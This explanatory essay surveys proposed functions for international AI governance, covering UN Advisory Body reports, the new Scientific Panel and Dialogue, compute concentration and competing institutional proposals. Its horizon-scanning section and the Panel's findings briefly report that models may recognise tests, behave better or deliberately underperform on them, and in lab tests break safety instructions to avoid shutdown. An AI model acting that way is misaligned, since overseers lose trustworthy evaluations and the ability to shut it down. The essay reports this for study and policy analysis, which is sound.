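# What an international body for AI governance should do: the functions proposed for it

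## What a function is, and which international bodies exist so far

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, organisations and habits of cooperation through which countries try to steer a technology that crosses their borders. Little of it is binding. Most enforceable law on AI comes from national governments and the European Union, while at the global level there are mainly declarations, voluntary standards, summits and some new United Nations (UN) bodies. Since 2023 the UN, academic researchers and several governments have proposed doing more, mostly by listing tasks for an international body, such as studying the risks of AI, collecting reports of accidents, aligning technical standards, sharing computing power with poorer countries, and checking that states and companies keep their commitments. People in the field call these tasks functions.

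Starting from tasks lets governments that disagree about whether the world needs an AI agency agree that somebody should track serious AI accidents, and argue later about who should do it. Tech Policy Press raised the same question in a review of the first UN proposals, asking whether the UN should develop institutions for this work or rely on the bodies it already has.

### Four terms

A function is a kind of work that a body performs, such as assessing risks or verifying compliance. A principle is a standard for how, or for whose benefit, people should do that work. For example, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) states the principle that AI should "be governed inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". It is the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General brought together in 2023. An institution is the organisation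 that does the work, with its members, staff, budget and procedures. Its mandate is the legal or political authority that fixes what it may do, on which subjects and with what powers.

An institution, a function, principles and a mandate all appear in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel). The institution is the Panel itself, a group of 40 experts who serve three-year terms. Its function is scientific assessment, guided by principles that include independence and scientific rigour. Its mandate is to give the UN one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, on civilian AI only.

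The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, is an older example of how function, institution and power can be separate. One of its functions is disease surveillance, which means collecting reports of outbreaks and warning other countries in time. States cooperated on this long before WHO existed. They held the first International Sanitary Conference in Paris in 1851, and for decades consuls and port doctors passed on news of cholera and plague without a permanent international office to gather it. Some surveillance still happens outside WHO. ProMED, an email service run by infectious-disease specialists, reported an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019.

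WHO, founded in 1948, has the staff and the mandate for surveillance but cannot do all of it. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. WHO may also collect unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. If the government stalls, WHO can share what it knows with other countries, but it cannot send in investigators without consent or impose penalties. The international team it convened to study the origins of COVID-19 reached Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases.

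Existing organisations already perform some AI governance functions, although no body is dedicated to the task. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), in which UN organisations surveyed their own work, concludes that they have already tested the main functions. These include research, standard-setting, monitoring and capacity building, which means helping countries acquire skills, institutions and equipment. Because the organisations were assessing themselves, this conclusion should be treated with some caution. The Board also cautions against applying lessons from civil aviation, shipping or nuclear energy directly to AI, because AI development is more decentralised. Five months later, the UN AI Advisory Body was less satisfied with the existing arrangements. It found that many UN entities touch on AI governance, but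 each has a specific mandate and none covers the subject as a whole.

### What it takes to build a frontier model, and who can

Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one requires compute (chips, data centres and processing time), data and skilled people.

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as programming problems, strengthening whatever leads to correct solutions.

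A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in the first stage at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, that gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.56 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, now an old model, on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in such work, so a single chip would need about 3,000 years to finish the training. Meta ran some 16,000 of them together, which cuts the time to a little over two months. According to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply. The chips for a run on that scale therefore cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

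Anyone with the right software can copy much of the public web for training data. But developers also pay for licensed archives and for exercises written by specialists, and they learn from how customers use their products, which a newcomer without customers can't do. The UN AI Advisory Body stressed the problem of "missing data": large parts of the world generate little material that developers could use, and researchers have linked this gap to bias in AI systems. Few engineers have kept tens of thousands of chips working on one training run, and they learned how at the companies that own the chips.

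Of these three inputs, compute is the easiest to count, since chips are physical objects that pass through customs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Ownership is as narrow. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by the count of Epoch AI. (The two figures are close by coincidence: 72% is a share by location and 71% a share by owner, and American companies also run data centres abroad.)

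The Chinese share is the least certain of these numbers because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

Training is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* sorts the models in Epoch AI's database by country and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Chips in other countries presumably do other work, such as running finished models for customers. The commercial gap between the two countries is wide. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

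Customs records don't cover data or talent, so the evidence that they are concentrated is weaker. They probably gather where the compute is, because engineers go where they can train large models and customers go to the companies that have trained them. By any of these measures, only a handful of companies, in two countries, have all three inputs at the frontier. Their users are much more widely spread, and GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) counts AI users in nearly 150 countries.

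A country's position is harder to determine further down the supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from raw materials to finished systems, and record which countries occupy each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place there. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four of the recorded activities take place in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov point out that hosting a company's headquarters or its activities does not by itself give a government control. An international body that wanted to count chips or inspect a data centre might therefore have to deal with both the owner's government and the host country's.

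### The bodies so far

Several older organisations began working on AI before the current proposals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, writes technical standards. Below are the bodies that governments and the UN have set up specifically for AI since 2023, and the documents that led to them.

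- October 2023: UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the Advisory Body, whose 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN negotiations.
- 21 December 2023: The Advisory Body launched its interim report, with seven functions for international governance as the central proposal, as announced in the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023).
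- 19 September 2024: The Advisory Body launched its final report, in which it turned from functions to seven recommendations, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.
- 22 September 2024: UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create both the panel and the dialogue.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, with the terms for both bodies, and did so without a vote, as the record of the UN General Assembly notes.
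- March 2026: The Panel held its first meeting.
- 7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) closed in Geneva, where the Panel had presented a report that its members wrote in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).
- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body outside the UN, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

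### Soft and hard functions

The Panel's function is to study, and the Dialogue's is to convene. Both functions are soft, in that the body works with what others choose to give it and a government that ignores the result loses at most some reputation. The UN's event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, and the resolution gives participants no power to bind anyone.

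Hard functions, such as inspection and enforcement, are those in which a body acts on a state or company that may not welcome it at the time. They need much more groundwork. States have to consent in advance, normally by treaty. Inspectors need a right of entry and the skill to recognise a breach, and there have to be consequences when they find one. These powers are often split between bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but if it finds that a state has broken its commitments, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, which decides on any sanctions.

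The UN AI Advisory Body left hard functions for later. Its seven recommendations are almost entirely soft, and it wrote that AI might one day call for "more resources and more authority" if the risks become more acute. It listed verification and enforcement, remedies for harm, and emergency response as "harder functions", but also the elaboration of norms, which diplomats do without coercion. The label fits that list loosely because many functions can be hard or soft, depending on the mandate. For example, the Advisory Body recommended that states voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents, which is soft. The same function would be hard if a treaty required states to report incidents within a day and allowed investigators to follow up.

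Soft functions are politically easy to agree on, which probably helps to explain why the General Assembly could create the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. The concentration of compute both helps and hinders hard functions such as inspections. Because so much compute is in the United States and in the hands of five companies, inspectors would have relatively few places to visit. But inspections without US consent would miss most of the world's AI chips, and inspections without China would miss the only other country with a large part in frontier training.

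Hard functions also depend on soft ones. Suppose states agreed to cap the compute a developer may use for a single training run. Before an inspector could determine whether a company had broken the cap, the parties would need to agree on how to count operations and decide whether later rounds of training count towards the total. Experts would have to work that out in a standards committee years before anyone inspected a data centre.

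## How the main proposals divide the work

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 applied the principle that form should follow function. It identified the functions needed and left open whether one institution or a network should perform them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) read this as a sign that the search for a single global institution had faded in less than a year and that many people now expected several overlapping ones.

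The interim report proposes seven functions:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what that implies.
2. Make different countries' governance efforts interoperable and ground them in international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, for instance through common rules on testing and liability.
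5. Promote cooperation on talent, compute, datasets and open-source models, in support of the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030).
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms.

A chart in the report ranks the functions in this order by "institutional hardness". The Advisory Body probably meant how much of an institution each function would need, since cooperation on compute ranks as harder than harmonising standards, although neither coerces anyone.

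It then split the work into fifteen subfunctions under three categories (research and analysis, enabling, and governing) and estimated how long each would take to set up.

- 6–12 months: scientific assessment, horizon scanning and risk classification (all research and analysis); inclusive participation, convening, and coordination of existing bodies (all governing).
- 12–24 months: access to benefits, capacity building, and joint research and development (all enabling); policy harmonisation and standard setting (both governing).
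- 24–36 months: norm elaboration, which includes negotiating treaties (governing).
- More than 36 months: enforcement, emergency response, and monitoring and verification (all governing).

The short estimates were optimistic. The Panel, which assesses the science, and the Dialogue, which convenes governments, first met more than two years after the interim report. But both were working within eleven months of the General Assembly's resolution on them, so most of the delay came earlier, while governments were deciding whether to create them.

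Some labels in the table don't match their contents. "Scientific assessment" there means a public review of international, regional and national AI policies, at least every six months. Elsewhere in the same report it means experts studying the technology. A government could learn from a policy review what its neighbours had enacted, but not whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. "Enforcement" covers mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute resolution and liability schemes, but the table doesn't mention penalties. The Advisory Body also put enforcement under the sixth function, on risks and incidents, rather than the seventh, on compliance. Incident reporting has no subfunction, and neither compute nor data appears in the table by name.

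Haste may explain some of this. David Kaye, a law professor, pointed out in Tech Policy Press that the Advisory Body released the report only two months after it was formed.

### From functions to institutions

Five months before the interim report, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had already sorted functions into possible institutions. Their subject was narrower, since they considered only highly capable, general-purpose systems. They identified eight functions and gave them to four model institutions:

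- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and distribute access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would conduct research on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse.

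Ho and colleagues then asked whether each function would serve each of four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risks. They answered yes, no or maybe. They gave monitoring compliance a "yes" for geopolitical risks but only a "maybe" for safety. They reason that governments may hesitate to regulate their own developers for fear of falling behind, and monitoring could reassure them that rivals are bound too.

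Safety research is the weakest entry on the map, with one "maybe" and no "yes", yet it has its own institution. Ho and colleagues worried that this institution could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and that those companies might refuse it the access it needed. The map records the judgement of eleven experts, several at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, who did not claim that their grouping was the best one.

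*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 Institute for Law and AI survey by Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits and access. For each model, it also gives existing examples from other fields and the main criticisms. The survey is a good guide to what people have proposed, but the number of proposals for a model is no evidence that it would work, because many borrow from the same few precedents, such as the nuclear inspectorate and the climate panel.

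### What the final report kept

The UN AI Advisory Body made these seven recommendations in its final report:

1. An international scientific panel, to publish an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and occasional reports on emerging issues.
2. A policy dialogue twice a year, for governments and others.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and to identify gaps.
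4. A capacity development network, linking training centres that would also offer compute and data.
5. A global fund for AI, for countries that cannot otherwise obtain these resources.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles for training data and model agreements for sharing it.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six and coordinate the UN's own work.

The table below compares the four lists. "Not separate" means the function has no category of its own, although it may be part of a broader one.

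| Function | UN AI Advisory Body, interim report | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | UN AI Advisory Body, final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment and horizon scanning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (panel) |
| Rating the risk of individual models | Yes | Not separate | Not separate | No |
| Convening governments | Yes | Not separate | Yes | Yes (dialogue) |
| Negotiating norms or treaties | Yes | Norms only | Yes | No |
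| Standards and compatible rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Softened (exchange and dialogue) |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Not separate | Softened (voluntary sharing) |
| Emergency response | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Joint research | Yes, for those without access to AI | Yes, on safety | Yes | Minor (fund) |
| Building frontier models | No | Yes | Not separate | No |
| Access to AI, compute and skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (network and fund) |
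| Data governance | Shared datasets only | Not separate | Not separate | Yes (framework) |
| Verification and enforcement | Yes, after 36 months | Monitoring of compliance | Yes | No |
| Controlling chips and other inputs | No | Yes | Not separate | No |
| Coordinating existing bodies | Yes | No | Not separate | Yes (AI office) |

Data governance is the main addition. The interim report had a guiding principle on data but no matching function, and commenters asked for one.

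The main functions left out are verification and enforcement. The Advisory Body had received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 expert consultations on particular topics. It reported feedback that states would have to accept treaty obligations before anyone could set up institutions to verify or enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for such institutions. It also found little appetite among governments for "an expensive new organization", and it considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. This reluctance shows that such functions are politically difficult, but they may still be necessary, and some of those consulted had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

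The interim report's timetable sensibly put negotiating norms and treaties before enforcement. The final report postpones both, so none of its seven recommendations creates a place to negotiate the treaty that enforcement is supposed to wait for. The Advisory Body warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. It proposed having experts watch for threats and sketched an agency that states could create later. That agency might set safety norms, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI.

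The final report dropped risk classification with less explanation. The interim report had proposed rating existing and upcoming models within a year, on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. The final report keeps only a general list of risk types, as one of the AI office's early tasks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has since revived the idea, proposing that countries agree on common risk categories and citing the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a precedent. The precedent fits only loosely, because the nuclear scale rates events that have already happened, while a risk category for AI has to cover harm that may never occur.

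### When a function should be international

None of these lists shows that an international body should perform a given function. Showing that requires three premises: the effects cross borders, states acting alone would provide too little of the function, and a common body would do better than a few states coordinating among themselves. The first two can be true of a function even when the third is false.

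The first premise is the easiest to defend. A company can train a model in one country, run it in another and sell it in many others. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harms are inherent in AI supply chains and will probably grow more frequent and severe. Ho and colleagues add that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home, because people can use foreign systems and accidents abroad can harm them. But some harms cross borders much less than others. If a city's welfare office uses a biased system to screen applicants, most of the harm falls on the city's residents, and their government has the motive and the legal power to stop it.

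States acting alone will do too little only when a task costs less than their combined gain but more than any single country's gain. Suppose that investigating AI incidents costs 10 units a year and that each of 100 countries gains 1 unit from the findings. Together they gain 100, so the work is worth doing, but no country will pay 10 to gain 1. Now suppose that one of those countries has so much AI that it gains 15. It will pay for the investigations without any international body, and the other 99 will benefit for free, though they will have no say in what it investigates.

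Governments may also regulate too little because companies can arrange their business to avoid strict jurisdictions, which is called regulatory arbitrage. *AI regulation*, a study of competition between jurisdictions, includes a simple three-step model of it. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or try to evade the rule, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or switches to rules that reach across jurisdictions. One possible outcome is no regulation, as the premise predicts. But in the last step, a government with a large market can act on its own, since few companies would give up that market to avoid a rule. Smaller countries don't have that option, so the premise is stronger for them.

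*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to sort functions in this way. It examines nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities (effects on people outside the country that makes the decision), regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity (some states lack the means to regulate well), and the need for interoperability.

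They found strong benefits from internationalising five areas: oversight of companies that rent out compute, content provenance (tracing where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and protocols for managing risk. They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that governments should handle those four areas nationally or with less internationalisation.

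The UN's choices match these results poorly. Incident monitoring is among the strongest cases, but the final report reduces it to voluntary sharing at a meeting. None of the seven recommendations covers oversight of compute providers, yet one proposes a data framework that includes data provenance, where Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits. This mismatch does not prove that the UN chose badly. The Advisory Body wanted the data framework partly to help countries and language groups that AI developers overlook, and that kind of fairness counts for little in a method based on states' reasons to cooperate. The ratings are also expert judgements, not measurements of how past cooperation turned out.

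Dennis and colleagues' factors bear on the first two premises but hardly on the third, which is seriously disputed. Companies' ability to evade national rules, for example, does not show whether the remedy should be a global body or an agreement among five governments. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue against consolidation on the grounds that only distributed networks can keep up with the pace of AI. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) questions how much uniformity countries need. It notes that the European Union tries to reduce bias through legal compliance while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations uses voluntary standards and notices to users, and argues that such different methods can achieve similar results. If so, countries may need a way to recognise each other's rules more than a body to write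 common ones. Voluntary standards are less reassuring for severe risks, where one developer ignoring them could affect everyone.

A small group also has an advantage in overseeing frontier models. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training, and the two could in principle reach it without waiting for some 190 other governments. Ho and colleagues accept that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that other countries may be harder to enlist later.

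The advantage may also be temporary. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from 2022 and 2023 that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs a billion dollars today would cost ten million in four years, within reach of many more countries and companies. A small group could still oversee the newest models, but not the older ones that had become cheap to copy. The third premise is therefore weak for functions aimed at a few frontier developers, but much stronger for incident reporting, because accidents can happen anywhere people use AI.

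### Criticism of the UN's classification

The most detailed critique came in *AI Global Governance*, a draft study written for two civil society organisations, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law. In it, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) objected that the Advisory Body had held up existing institutions as models without examining how well they worked or how they affected human rights. The omission was awkward because one of the Advisory Body's own guiding principles was to anchor AI governance in human rights.

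Canales and colleagues assessed seventeen actual or proposed mechanisms. They praised CERN, the European physics laboratory, for keeping its decisions free from the influence of particular governments and companies, but found no way for civil society to take part in them. Gavi, a partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, gives civil society a permanent seat on its board. But the people who receive the vaccines have no direct voice there, and critics say Gavi has favoured new, expensive vaccines over wider access to cheaper ones. A body that copied either model for AI could share resources effectively and still leave out the people it was meant to serve.

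They also proposed their own classification of five functions: research development, access, risk monitoring, accountability and coordination. They wanted the UN to begin with scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination, and to build more agreement before setting up the rest. They argued that the UN should fully assess any new body's likely effects on human rights, and publish the findings, before creating it.

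Canales and colleagues' classification is simpler than the UN's but has faults of its own. It puts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research, under risk monitoring alongside the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers in the financial system. It has no separate category for technical standards, and they acknowledged not assessing the bodies that write them. They relied mainly on public sources and a few interviews.

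Experts at a workshop in London raised a different problem, which was that the functions themselves were vague. According to the Royal Society's summary of the discussion, *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024), they found it unclear what counts as an AI incident and whom the harmonised standards were for. They gave the example of a self-driving car crash, which could fall to both an AI incident body and the transport authorities. The Advisory Body had co-hosted the workshop, so it heard these objections while it could still revise its proposals.

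The UN AI Advisory Body came closest to a reply in its final report, where it wrote that its human rights principle had received the strongest support in the consultations and applied to every recommendation. It also drew lessons from several of the institutions that Canales and colleagues had examined, including CERN and the nuclear and aviation agencies, though mainly about what made them effective. It put scientific assessment and coordination first, much as Canales and colleagues had asked. But none of its seven recommendations calls for an assessment of how a new UN body would itself affect human rights.

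## Horizon scanning and scientific assessment

All four lists compared above include the study of AI and its risks, and the UN has gone further with this function than with most others. But "studying AI" covers at least four activities, which need different skills and produce different results. One emerging risk can illustrate all four, namely that a model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and behave better in the test. If so, much of the value is lost from the tests that developers run before releasing a model, which check whether it would, for instance, help someone build a weapon or ignore an order to stop.

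Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of risks and opportunities that are not yet established. For example, someone looking for signs that AI models can recognize tests might have noticed a March 2024 report from an Anthropic employee, who had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a long set of documents and asked Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a test. One anecdote proves little, and most early signs lead nowhere, so people who do this work have to accept many false alarms.

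Scientific assessment is an expert judgement of what existing evidence shows and how certain it is. For its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) used research published by July 2026. The Panel concluded that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that a model that also deceives could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

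Forecasters attach a probability and a date to an event, such as a 30% chance (an invented figure) that a leading developer will withdraw a model by the end of 2028 because it behaved differently when tested. Anyone can check the forecasts afterwards and see how often a forecaster is right.

Risk classification puts a risk into a category that determines what people do about it. On the scale in the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, officials would have to decide whether a model that games its tests is "untenable" or merely worrying, which depends partly on how much risk they are willing to accept. In its final report, the body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and instead sorted risks by what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. A model that games its tests is hard to place in these categories because it causes no harm until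 something else goes wrong.

### How the climate panel writes a report

Proposals for assessing AI often start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It does no research of its own. Its scientists judge what the published research shows, and its member governments take part at several points:

1. Experts draft an outline of the report, and governments approve it.
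2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a board of scientists whom the governments elect, makes the selection.
3. The authors write a first draft, stating how confident they are in the main findings, and outside experts review it.
4. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments comment on the new version. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.
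5. The authors finish the report and draft a short summary for policymakers, on which governments comment again.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until they agree on every sentence. The authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support. Governments then accept the full report without editing it.

A complete cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

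Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding that its own delegates accepted. It also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 the full report included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, but governments cut them from the summary. The Council on Foreign Relations says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

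The UN's Panel for AI copies some features of the IPCC. Its members summarise existing research, come from many countries, avoid recommending policies and present their work to a political forum. But governments do not review the drafts or approve the outline or summary. The UN AI Advisory Body had named the IPCC as a precedent but warned against copying any existing body directly.

During the negotiations, governments argued about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the developing countries wanted a limited channel for guiding the Panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, defended the result at the launch of its report,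 according to a UN transcript. He said that people who had watched the wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

The Panel also skipped the open review by outside experts that the IPCC's drafts go through, and left wider consultation with such experts until after it had published.

### What 348 experts said in 2024

The UN tried a quicker method before the Panel existed. In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy ran a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, for the UN AI Advisory Body. The office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, then added others through referrals, especially from regions that such discussions often leave out. Between 13 and 25 May, 348 experts from 68 countries answered. Half were nationals of Western countries, including 72 Americans, and 127 reported technical expertise in developing AI.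 Because the office recruited respondents through contacts, the results cannot be generalized to all AI experts.

Of those who gave an opinion, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. About three-quarters expected technical change to speed up. The experts also rated 14 possible harms, including these:

| Possible harm | Concerned or very concerned |
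|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | Under 50% |
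| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Under 50% |

African respondents were the most concerned overall, and women were more concerned than men about every harm on the list. The gap between women and men was widest on human rights violations, which women rated 4.12 out of 5 on average and men rated 3.49. A panel drawn mostly from men in rich countries would probably have ranked the harms differently.

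The Advisory Body described the survey as part of a horizon-scanning exercise, but rating a list of known harms is closer to an opinion poll. The horizon scanning was in the open questions, where people could name trends that weren't on the list. Among those very concerned about unintended harms, one in six mentioned AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Respondents overall rated autonomous behaviour near the bottom of the list, but two years later the Panel called agents a "governance step change". The low rating may still have been right for the 18 months the question covered, which ended in November 2025.

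### How the Panel was chosen

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly resolution that sets the Panel's terms, the Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends a list of people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify which conflicts disqualify a candidate or require anyone to publish the disclosures.

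An earlier draft shows that governments bargained over the Panel's membership. In July 2025 the UN General Assembly text limited the number of members from any one employer but not of any one nationality, and it did not mention nominations by governments. The final text added a nationality limit, which restricts any one country's weight on the Panel. It also asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, which gives governments some influence over who joins.

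*UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants. Most members are AI experts. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

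Governments had adopted the Panel's terms without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the appointment of its members. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. The Associated Press reports that she also said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection of members had not been transparent.

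The objection about authority is weak against this Panel, which cannot regulate anyone or even recommend a policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because UN bodies screened the candidates, the Secretary-General chose the names, and the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. Ukraine also objected that the Russian member had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

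### What the Panel found

The members released their preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa put the writing itself at about a month and a half. These are the main findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI:

- AI is improving quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- Methods for measuring and controlling AI are falling behind. No scientific guarantee exists that agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
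- A few private companies make many of the important decisions. In 2025, 91% of notable models came from the private sector. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13.
- AI brings real benefits where other services support it. In India it has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, within a care network that could treat them.
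- Most languages are badly served. In Tigrinya, spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, but people rarely measure whether they work.

The members acknowledged uncertainties, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it increases the danger from biological weapons. On jobs, they cited an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and a Danish study that found almost no effect. They took this as evidence that the same technology can have different results in different countries. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so the two results are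 not directly comparable.

Because its mandate covers only civilian AI, the Panel could not study the use of AI in armed conflict, the second-highest concern in the 2024 survey.

At the launch, according to the United Nations' record, Ressa described the findings as the floor of the members' concern, because forty people had to agree and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. Requiring agreement is reasonable for a scientific assessment, since it lets governments be fairly confident that the findings are not one faction's view, but it works poorly for horizon scanning because forty people are least likely to agree on weak early signs. The Panel may also publish shorter thematic briefs whenever it chooses. These are better suited to early warnings, though the Council on Foreign Relations points out that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

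### A second assessment with the same chair

At least one other international group does this work. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Its interim edition was the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) from DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

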